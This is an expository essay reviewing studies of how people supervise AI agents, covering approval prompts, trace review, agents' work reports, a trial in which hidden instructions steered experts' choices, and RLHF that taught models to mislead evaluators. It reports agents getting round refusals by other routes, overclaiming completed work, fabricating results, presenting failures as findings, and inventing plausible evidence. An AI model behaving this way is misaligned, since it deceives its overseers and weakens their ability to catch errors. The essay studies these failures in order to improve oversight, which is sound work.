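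Even experienced users let more than 90% of turns proceed without intervening, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Like a high approval rate, this does not prove neglect. Among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 in the last months of 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interruptions can fall because the agent has improved, or rise because the user is watching more closely or the work has become harder. To tell whether supervision works, researchers would have to plant errors in the work of people who supervise this way, as Anthropic did with prompts.

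The surveys suggest that some people supervise their agents and others have largely stopped. Salerno and colleagues found that 69% of practitioners interrupt, redirect or stop their agents when necessary, but 40% let them run with little monitoring, so some evidently do both. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said they watched the output and intervened when needed. But developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. If experienced users were replacing approval with something better, these developers would probably have used other safeguards more.

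Unlike approval, supervision can't stop an action that finishes before anyone can react, such as a command that deletes a folder. It can only stop slower mistakes, such as an agent spending ten minutes on the wrong approach. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because developers can test and compare the results before releasing them. The finance clerk can't test a payment that has already left the bank.

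### Taking the prompts away

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. By December it was the usual starting mode in the terminal and the VS Code editor on every plan. Users can still choose manual approval, and some actions, such as deleting critical folders, normally bring up a prompt anyway.

Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves, rather than rely on the check, for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on. In March it wrote that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

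This advice is consistent with the experiment, which measured how ordinary testers behave, not what a careful reviewer can do. But it assumes that whoever reviews the production change will be careful. The same developer may have spent months clicking "approve", or may now see so few prompts that they are out of practice. They might well pay more attention to a change they know is dangerous than they did to the fiftieth routine command. Anthropic asks people to check these changes but has published no catch rate for them.

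Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, is more sceptical of human approval. In remarks that The Next Web reported in June 2026, he argued that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to emergency-room nurses, who respond to every alarm on the first day but become less careful after weeks of false ones, until eventually someone misses a real emergency. Brandwine argued from experience and analogy and offered no measurements, but the decline that Anthropic measured two months later fits his argument.

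Brandwine also described how agents work around refusals. An agent asked to upgrade a database may decide to delete and recreate it, and when it finds that it lacks permission, it looks for another way to do the same thing. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route. A reviewer can therefore catch a dangerous action and still not prevent the harm. Brandwine said that telling the agent why it may not do something works much better.

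His alternative is "accountability end to end". Whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for what it does, even without approving each step, and the logs record which agent acted on whose behalf. Responsibility may make people think harder before they deploy an agent, though making pilots accountable did little to improve their performance in the simulator. It also can't undo a deletion, and Amazon relies on other measures to prevent deletions, including fixed bans on destructive actions and a maximum set of privileges for each agent.

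Amazon also still uses human review. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the company added reviews by senior engineers after internal documents described a "trend of incidents" linked to AI-assisted changes. Amazon maintained that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that an engineer caused it by following bad advice an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. These reviews conflict with Brandwine's argument less than they seem to, because a senior engineer judges a whole change once, while Brandwine was talking about people who approve one action after another.

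## Can people find the errors in an agent's finished work?

Unlike someone answering permission prompts, someone reviewing a finished task can see everything the agent did, take their time, and decide only once. People who are poor at approving single actions might therefore do better at reviewing the whole result.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can find such errors using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses websites, runs code and handles files. Its trace lists the steps of the plan, describes each action and summarises each group of actions. Screenshots appear beside the text, and clicking an action shows the matching screenshot. The final answer comes with a summary of how the agent reached it.

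### Small errors in a long record

In the first of three studies, twelve employees of a large technology company, all familiar with agents, ran three tasks at the same time. They could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. One of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in an online basket went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers. The third task was to work out how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets, and ten of twelve attempts got the wrong answer.

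The most common cause was a youth price the agent couldn't find. In six attempts, it estimated the price and carried on. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer. Only two of the twelve noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, one because the agent had asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway.

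In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the basket, but the basket held only two. The participant read the log and believed it.

Part of the difficulty was that the question had more than one reasonable answer. The aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and the three participants who noticed disagreed on whether to use the average, the maximum or the weekend price. So a reviewer has to find both mistakes and choices they didn't know they had left open.

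### Three ways to shorten the trace

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited summary explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met according to its trace. Below these, it listed the agent's assumptions.

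The second study had twelve participants, eight of whom had also been in the first. They judged finished answers using each display and could still open the original trace.

| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

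The specification did best, but each figure for wrong answers comes from only 23 judgements, and the flowchart and the specification differ by six (9 against 15). Each display also had its own tasks, some of which may have been easier. Participants ranked the full trace last for overall preference but first as an aid to checking.

### Faster checks and more confidence

In the third study, the researchers linked an improved specification to the full trace, so that clicking a requirement or assumption led to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

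| | Original trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when the person found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The study reports its effects as Hedges' g, as do the meta-analyses of people working with AI. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. People who found an error did so about 40 seconds sooner with the new display, a medium effect (g = −0.65). The gain in accuracy was less than small (g = 0.18). The largest effect was on the confidence of people who missed an error, which was higher with the new display (g = 0.85). If confidence follows a bell curve, there is a nearly three-in-four chance that a randomly chosen person who missed an error with the new display would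 be more confident than one who missed an error with the old trace.

The published averages also imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The slight gain in accuracy came entirely from people no longer rejecting correct answers.

With the original trace, people were much surer when they accepted a correct answer than when they accepted a wrong one, so a manager could have asked reviewers how sure they were and rechecked the approvals they doubted. That difference disappeared with the new display, so asking would have been useless.

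Twelve people are too few to settle any of this. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.52 to 0.94 for accuracy, which covers anything from a medium loss to a large gain. For the time taken to find errors, it runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the display may not have saved any time. For confidence after a miss, it runs from 0.01 to 1.88, from almost no effect to a very large one. The confidence result was also the most striking of several comparisons, and such results often shrink when someone repeats the study.

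The participants all worked for a large technology company and had used agents before. They knew their job was to judge the answers, and many did the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in daily life.

### Why a reasonable process persuades people

In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the process seemed sound. One wrote that the overall process "looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done something similar. Others were reassured because the display showed evidence for every requirement they could think of.

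An agent can follow a good plan and still carry out one step badly, so a reasonable process is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Suppose the process looks reasonable in 95% of runs that end in a right answer and in 80% of runs that end in a wrong one. A reviewer who starts out 50% confident in the answer should be only 54% confident after seeing a reasonable process. In the aquarium task, the reviewer learns very little from reading the plan's "find the ticket prices" step, but could find out whether the answer is right by looking up the youth price.

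People also checked the parts that were easy to check. In the third study, many redid the arithmetic or compared the text with the screenshots but missed an error elsewhere. The researchers had put a green tick on every requirement the agent claimed in its trace to have met, even when the claim was false, and they suspect that a column of ticks raised people's confidence.

Seeing an agent's process can help people find mistakes in how the steps fit together. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared chat logs with diagrams of an agent's workflow. In one task the agent had sent relevant and irrelevant articles to the wrong destinations, and the diagram made this much easier to notice. Such a diagram wouldn't reveal a guessed ticket price, because the step that looks up prices is in the right place.

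### A right answer from one fly

Checking only the answer has its own problem, which Passi and Singh (2026) observed during fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and describe in *The Oversight Fallacy*. Researchers there were testing whether agents could do ordinary laboratory work, such as comparing how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed and then average those speeds across the flies.

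The agent's answer fell within the permitted margin, and the team at first counted it as a success. They found out only by going through the agent's steps that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at about the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same shortcut would give a wrong answer if the chosen fly were unusually fast or slow for its group.

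In another task, the agent had to label the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher quickly checked the labels by plotting the left and right legs, which should alternate as the fly walks. Such a plot exposes large mistakes but can miss small ones. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code would still run, and the plot would still look plausible.

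People would catch more of these errors if they read the whole record, but few have time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents worked out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to name the two cities, and the log ran to 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

A summary short enough to read has to leave out most of that log, and its writer can't know in advance which detail will turn out to be wrong. "Averaged the speeds of the flies" describes what the agent should have done, but omits that it used only one fly. The specification is meant to avoid this problem by listing assumptions, but it would have helped here only if someone had recognised the use of one fly as an assumption.

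The fieldwork does not show how often such errors occur. They were also unusually easy to find in this laboratory, because its researchers were looking for failures and had set the expected answers themselves.

### Do people notice when they stop checking?

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) begins with interviews of 12 regular AI users. Some deliberately skipped checks when the work was unimportant, while others realised only afterwards that they had skipped them. One said an AI's citation of an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it".

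The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained a defect that made the automated checks fail, and in the remaining two it contained a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. Participants knew that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

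In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the compulsory check, but they often checked the wrong thing. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence without seeing what it meant.

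Silent defects also reach real users. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent from the app-building company Lovable that wrote a login check backwards, so it blocked permitted users and admitted everyone else. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

People had some sense of how hard they had tried, but not of whether it was enough. Those who caught one silent defect and missed the other usually rated themselves as more thorough on the one they caught. They also spent longer on the defects they fixed (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 for the others), although some of that time must have gone into the repair itself.

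A visible failure may briefly make people look harder for errors. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases come from only six people, and the overall catch rate was about the same before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

Learning about their own mistakes seems to have helped more. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better aimed and they understood the results better, though they didn't check more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Their confidence hardly changed, so they had not become better at knowing when they had missed an error.

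### Does helping with the plan lead to better-placed trust?

People might judge an agent's work better if they were involved from the start. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some could do neither.

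The researchers counted a person's trust as well placed if they trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. Trust was well placed about half the time in all four groups. People nearly always trusted the perfect plans, but they also trusted most of the flawed ones, which were neatly organised and covered most of what the task required. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

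Most people who could edit plans did so. Their edits improved a plan that combined two currency trades in one step, which would have led the agent to make only one of them. But people also edited the three perfect plans and made them worse on average.

Supervising the actions worked better in one task, where the agent often chose a travel itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could correct its actions raised the success rate from about 5% to 22%. Taking part in both stages was more mentally demanding and lowered people's confidence, and it didn't make them any better at judging when to trust the agent.

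The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was far weaker than current models. A current model's plans would contain fewer flaws, but the remaining flaws would probably look at least as plausible.

### When the agent's report is wrong

Many people read only the agent's closing report, not the plan or the trace. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. Unsupported claims may be true, so the share of reports with a false claim is probably lower.

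The researchers also studied cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem. About 69% of those claims overstated success. In one, a user reported that a database's tables were missing, and the agent announced a fix. The same errors came back because the new code discarded every instruction it was meant to run. Resolving such a case took 4.3 more user messages and nearly 13 minutes on average. Unchallenged claims took up no extra time at first, but users went on believing them.

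In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files. In 68% of runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though the researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen a single line of it. In 80% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review in its report or didn't mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

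Agents' admissions of failure seem to be more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested agents on building other agents. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed the work was complete, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but these results suggest that a reviewer with little time should spend it on the reports that claim completion.

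Research reports have the same problem. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation in which coding agents produced made-up or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected.

### When checking costs more than doing

A reviewer who can't rely on the report has to check the work, which may take longer than doing it. Let D be the time a person would need to do the task, I the time to instruct the agent, V the time to check the result, and q the chance that the check fails and the person has to do the task after all. Delegating saves time only when I + V + qD is less than D, or

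V < (1 − q)D − I

Suppose the aquarium question takes 10 minutes by hand and one minute to type, and the agent's answer fails the check a quarter of the time. For the agent to save time, checking must take less than 6.5 minutes. Participants in the third Magentic-UI study took just under four minutes per answer, within that limit, but they missed almost half of the wrong answers. A check thorough enough to catch the errors they missed might have used up the time saved.

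He et al. expect people to give up on an agent once controlling it takes more effort than doing the task themselves. But people can also keep using the agent without checking its work, which saves the most time but leaves the errors in. Some of the people Dissanayake et al. interviewed did this when they were in a hurry.

How long checking takes depends on what the reviewer wants to know. Someone with a list of five tuna appetisers can confirm in a minute or two that each one is an appetiser and contains tuna. To confirm that the list is complete, they have to search the website, which is the task they gave the agent. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study said they trusted that the agent's search was complete because "I can't really check that". In the file reviews, agents often got claims of completeness wrong. A finance clerk can compare fifteen payments with fifteen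 invoices fairly quickly, but has to go through the inbox to be sure that the agent didn't overlook another invoice.

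## Who decides when the agent lays out the choices?

A reviewer can check every fact in an agent's work, find nothing wrong and still have little say in the result. Suppose the clerk's fifteen invoices come to $60,000 and the account holds $45,000. The agent could pay the oldest bills first, which keeps suppliers patient, or the bills that offer a discount for early payment, which saves money. If it proposes only one of these options, with a good reason, the clerk will find no error in it and may never think of the other.

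To measure this kind of influence when two answers are defensible, researchers have to change which one the agent favours and see whether people's choices change. Experiments with planted errors can't measure it, because they count how often people accept an answer the researchers know is wrong.

### A coin flip behind each choice

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial, *Who's Aligned to Whom*, which Anthropic published in October 2026. The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something has had. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative that had offered its members a voluntary advice programme. They had to estimate whether the advice had made farms more productive, then recommend expanding or ending the programme.

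The task involved five decisions, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per dollar of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjusted levels | Difference-in-differences |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only farms that enrolled |
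| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | Roll out | Discontinue |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions, hidden from participants, to make a strong but honest case for that option without falsifying data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the other option. If nobody opposed the agent just to be contrary, about 72% of the choices would have changed had the coin flip led the agent to favour the other option. The other 28% would have stayed the same, and half of those matched the agent by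 luck.

According to the paper, as quoted in KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent's influence came from "making the case for only one option". The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the alternative. On 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about other options.

On 77% of the decisions, the agent also gave its view before the participant had taken a side. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency of a first number or proposal to pull later judgments towards it, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. But anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, far more often than when it agreed. There were probably only a couple of dozen of these disagreements, since the agent so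 often went first. Still, they suggest that forming one's own view beforehand, a common remedy, gives only partial protection.

### How early choices settle a later one

The agent had much less direct effect on the final recommendation. The experts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy if the agent favoured it, but a difference at least that large would occur about 7% of the time even if the agent had no effect (p = 0.069). Taken alone, this result might suggest that the experts deferred to the agent on technical details but made the main decision themselves.

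The four earlier decisions undermine that reading. The researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations knowing only which options the coin flips had favoured in those decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The coin flips were unrelated to the participants' skill, care or opinion of the programme.

Suppose, for example, that following the advice raises a farm's yield from 5 to 5.5 tonnes per hectare and its costs from $1,000 to $1,150 per hectare. Yield per hectare goes up by 10%, but yield per dollar goes down by about 4%. An analyst who measures yield per hectare will probably recommend expanding the programme, while one who measures yield per dollar will probably recommend ending it.

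Weighting can also reverse the answer. If nine small farms each gain 10% and one large farm, which grows 60% of the crop, loses 10%, the simple average is an 8% gain, but the average weighted by production is a 2% loss.

The method of comparison matters because joining was voluntary, and better-run farms may have been more likely to join. Suppose yields rose from 6 tonnes to 6.5 on the enrolled farms and from 5 to 5.5 on the others. Comparing the two groups' yields after the programme, even with adjustments for known differences such as soil, could make part of the original 1-tonne gap look like an effect of the advice. Difference-in-differences compares the change in each group, which is half a tonne for both, so it shows no effect. But this method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme, which may be false.

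By the time an analyst reaches the recommendation, these choices have produced a single estimate, and the recommendation seems to follow from the evidence. The analyst can make the final decision honestly and carefully, and feel that it is their own, even though a different arbitrary choice an hour earlier would have led them to the opposite conclusion.

The 82% figure is less reliable than the 86%. It comes from an exploratory analysis with about three participants for each of the 16 possible combinations of four coin flips. The researchers also tested whether the agent could get people to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. The effect was 23 points, but chance could explain it (p = 0.110), so the trial doesn't establish how far people would follow an agent against their own estimates.

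### Whose reasons were they?

Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Participants who had followed the agent on every decision were as confident as the others, and nobody suspected that its preferences had been planted.

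The title of KIberblick's article, which translates as "Experts follow the agent without noticing", claims more than the evidence shows. Analysts asked why they measured yield per hectare will normally give a reason for the measure, not say who suggested it. Each option also has a limited number of arguments in its favor, so some overlap with the agent's was likely anyway, though this is a weaker explanation for near-identical wording. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along.

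People can be wrong about what influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents and students saw property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the estate agents as much as the students, but the students admitted it, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment.

Organisations face much the same problem whether people are unaware of the agent's influence or just don't mention it. A manager who asks for a written justification as proof of independent review may receive the agent's own argument with a person's name under it. Turner similarly concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

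### How much the trial can show

The 86% is not an estimate of how often experts defer to agents at work. The management scholar Nicolai Foss makes this point in a November 2026 essay about the trial, quoted at length in *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (Heil, 2026). Hidden instructions deliberately amplified the agent's preferences, and the trial tested a fairly small group of people on only one task. Their choices had no real consequences, so they had little reason to spend effort on the alternatives. They also knew the statistical methods but not the subject, and almost a third had two years' experience of analysis or less. Someone who had worked with farms might have held firmer views about what to measure.

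All 50 participants worked with an AI agent, so the trial can't show whether a well-prepared human colleague would have swayed them just as much.

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance prevents researchers from picking whichever defensible analysis gives the most striking result, a freedom the trial's participants also had. A 72-point effect is too large for such choices to explain, but they could matter for a borderline result like the 17-point one.

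Ordinary agents also have preferences, though a coin flip doesn't decide them. When the researchers ran the agent 123 times without assigning it a side, it made the same combination of choices in 91% of the runs. It would take another trial to find out how hard an ordinary agent argues for those choices and how many people follow it.

### Is agreeing a mistake?

Participants who followed the agent did nothing wrong by the trial's standards, since the researchers had picked only defensible options. Someone who adopts a reasonable method after hearing a good argument for it has saved time with no obvious downside. Without the agent, they might have chosen whatever method they learned first, which is about as arbitrary. Foss also notes that an AI may point people to better assumptions or catch errors they would have missed.

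But statistically equally sound options can serve different people. A farmer in debt cares about yield per dollar, while a cooperative with contracts to fill may care more about the total harvest. Choosing between these options means deciding what the programme is for, and the cooperative would presumably want to be consulted. Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain why its choices suit the question and how other choices would change the conclusion. In the example above, a report that gave both the 10% gain and the 4% loss would have let the cooperative choose.

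The trial also exposes a security problem. A few hidden instructions changed most of the participants' choices without the agent having to say anything false. Anyone who can write an agent's instructions, such as a supplier with a product to sell, could try the same thing. KIberblick points out that a review looking only for errors won't catch this, because the chosen option isn't an error.

In an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026), the legal scholar Thomas Smith grants that deferring to a machine is often rational when its advice is reliably better than one's own. But Smith worries that people who defer for years, in institutions that demand a justification only from those who depart from the recommendation, may lose the abilities that meaningful control requires. Kant blamed this kind of dependence on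 a lack of courage. Smith thinks that diagnosis doesn't fit because each decision to defer was sound, so telling people to think for themselves won't help. Smith's argument is philosophical, but requiring a justification only for departures can discourage people from departing from a recommendation at all, as with the override reports mentioned earlier.

### Advice that comes with reasons

Organisations often ask for an AI's reasons so that people can judge its advice instead of just accepting it. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasons have this effect. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 community screeners assessed 48 entries to MIT Solve's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. Some worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, with or without a written rationale.

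Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI assistance were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendations than evaluators without it, especially when the AI recommended rejection. Fluent, consistent rationales seemed to increase agreement, perhaps because people took coherence as a sign that the recommendation was correct.

Both groups that saw the AI's advice screened entries better than the group without it, which supports the view that deferring can be sensible. However, Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post about the experiment, reports that a written explanation can make advice more persuasive without making people's decisions more accurate. The post also says that the benchmark was the judgment of four human experts. Better performance therefore meant agreeing with those four more often, and other experts might reasonably have favoured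 different entries. Agreement on rejections is also the hardest kind to check later, because a rejected project may never go ahead.

In a 2024 version of the paper, Lane and colleagues reported that people agreed with the AI more when they engaged more deeply with its subjective reasons for failing an entry, so thinking harder about the advice did not always make them more independent. The pattern was stronger where the AI gave no written rationale, perhaps because people supplied the missing arguments themselves. But people chose how deeply to engage, so those already inclined to agree may have engaged more.

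### The right to decide and control over the decision

Foss explains the Anthropic trial using a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Formal authority is the right to make a decision, and real authority is effective control over it. A manager may have the right to approve an investment, but if the manager relies entirely on the analyst who gathered the figures, the analyst has most of the control.

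Participants in the trial had all the formal authority, since they could reject any suggestion and no choice took effect without them. The coin flips showed how often the outcome depended on what the agent favoured, and therefore how much real authority the participants had given up.

It is less clear who gained that authority. Foss points out that AI agents are not subordinates with incentives in the usual sense. In the trial, control passed to the researchers who wrote the hidden instructions. In an office, it might pass to whoever configured the agent or to the company that trained it, and they may not know that they are influencing how a farming cooperative measures its harvest.

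Shaping the options can matter more than choosing among them. In *The autonomy paradox* (2026), a World Economic Forum opinion article, the technology executive Tony Bader gives the example of a recruiter who approves candidates from an AI-generated shortlist. The recruiter is free to choose anyone on the list, but the system has already excluded the other candidates.

Foss thinks real oversight requires expertise, independent judgment and effective authority, including enough time and freedom from pressure to approve. The trial is mainly evidence about independent judgment. Participants had relevant training and could overrule the agent, but most considered the question in the terms the agent had given them. A UK parliamentary committee set a similar standard in September 2026. Crick (2026) reports in *Human rights in the loop* that the committee wanted reviewers to be informed and independent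 enough that the system's output has not simply shaped their view.

### Three approvals from one analysis

Organisations often guard against one person's poor judgment by asking several people to approve a decision. Foss warns that this may fail when the approvers all use the same AI. If three departments recommend an investment after working with the same system, their agreement may come from shared premises rather than three independent evaluations.

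The trial's figures can be used to estimate how much agreement a shared agent can produce. Suppose two analysts work separately on the four decisions, and that without AI each option is equally popular. They would match on all four one time in 16. If both use agents with the same leanings and follow those leanings 86% of the time, they would match on all four about a third of the time. Their manager might take this agreement as a sign that the method is sound.

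Approvals are also weaker evidence when they rest on shared premises. Suppose an investment has an even chance of being good, and each department approves 80% of good investments and 30% of bad ones. Three independent approvals raise the chance that it is good to 95%. If all three departments simply adopt the same AI analysis, the second and third approvals add no evidence, and the chance is only 73%. Most organisations would fall between these extremes, because departments also have their own knowledge.

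Running the agent again does little to check its choices either. If it makes the same combination of choices in 91% of runs, two runs will match at least 83% of the time, whether or not those choices suit the organisation.

Sometimes an organisation wants this consistency. Two people who apply for the same benefit should not get different answers because their caseworkers learned different methods. But if the common method is poor, it affects every applicant, and comparing caseworkers' decisions won't reveal the problem. The three departments could each check the investment's figures against their own records, catch any errors, and still all approve it on a measure of success that none of them chose.

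## How can people judge work they could not have done themselves?

Someone who can't solve a Sudoku puzzle can still check a finished one by comparing it with the printed clues and making sure that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. This takes a few minutes however hard the puzzle was. Similarly, someone who couldn't have written a formal proof can check that each line follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A company's five-year strategy can't be checked this way, because a reviewer who couldn't have written it has little to compare it with, and its results will arrive years later, mixed up with the effects of luck and competitors' actions.

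A clerk can supervise a far more skilled agent if the work is much easier to check than to do. But if checking the work is as hard as doing it, someone who couldn't do it can only take it on trust, even with plenty of time and attention.

### When is checking easier than doing?

People can check work they couldn't have done if they can name something that would show it to be wrong, look for it without relying on the agent, and do so at a reasonable cost before the action becomes irreversible. Parts of the same job can differ widely on this test:

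| Part of the invoice task | What would show an error | Can the clerk look in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Total of the fifteen payments | A different sum | Yes, with a calculator |
| A supplier's new bank account | The supplier denies changing it | Yes, with a phone call |
| Claim that no invoice is missing | Another invoice in the inbox | Only by repeating the search |
| A program the agent wrote to match invoices | A wrong match | Only for the invoices the clerk tries |
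| Whom to pay first when cash is short | A lost supplier or a wasted discount | No, this may take months to appear |

The clerk can check the total and the bank account without knowing how the agent arrived at them. The matching program is harder to check. A single wrong match shows that it is faulty, but it could get a hundred right and still fail on a credit note or an invoice in euros. Someone reviewing a long codebase has the same problem on a larger scale.

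A clerk deciding whom to pay first can't look up the right answer at the time. A doctor reviewing a long-term treatment plan is in a similar position. Even the outcome may not show whether the plan was right, because a patient can do badly on the right plan.

Reviewers can also miss errors when the reported facts are easy to confirm. The research group Epoch AI gave agents tasks that its staff regularly do and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models met 65% of those standards, doing better on coding and data analysis than on work that needed judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was testing could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reviewer who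 recalculated the 22% would have got the same figure. To find the mistake, they had to ask why those runs returned no answer, which someone who had never designed such an experiment might not think to do.

### What happens when approval is the target?

People's judgments also shape AI models during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. If the raters can't tell a right answer from one that is only convincing, this training rewards answers for being convincing.

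*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens by comparing the same models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In one, 35 people had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run and test. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

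| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval | Catch rate before RLHF | Catch rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% |

People approved more answers after the training, although the answers were hardly more likely to be right. Harder questions can't have caused the fall in catch rates, because the rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after the training. In the first reading test, people misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, while guessing would have misjudged about half.

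The evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on the trained programming model's programs. But the trained reading model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow and that passed the few tests people typically tried. One of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluator tried but only 27% of the full set.

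When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, the models did improve, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the flawed reward, not the training method itself, caused the problem.

The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to current agents. The models were small, and evaluators had three minutes to judge passages averaging around 3,700 words, which most people would need about five times as long to read. They had to rely on the model's own argument, and with an hour they would surely have caught more. In the programming task, passing the two simplest tests stood in for human approval, so training directly rewarded the model for satisfying simple tests.

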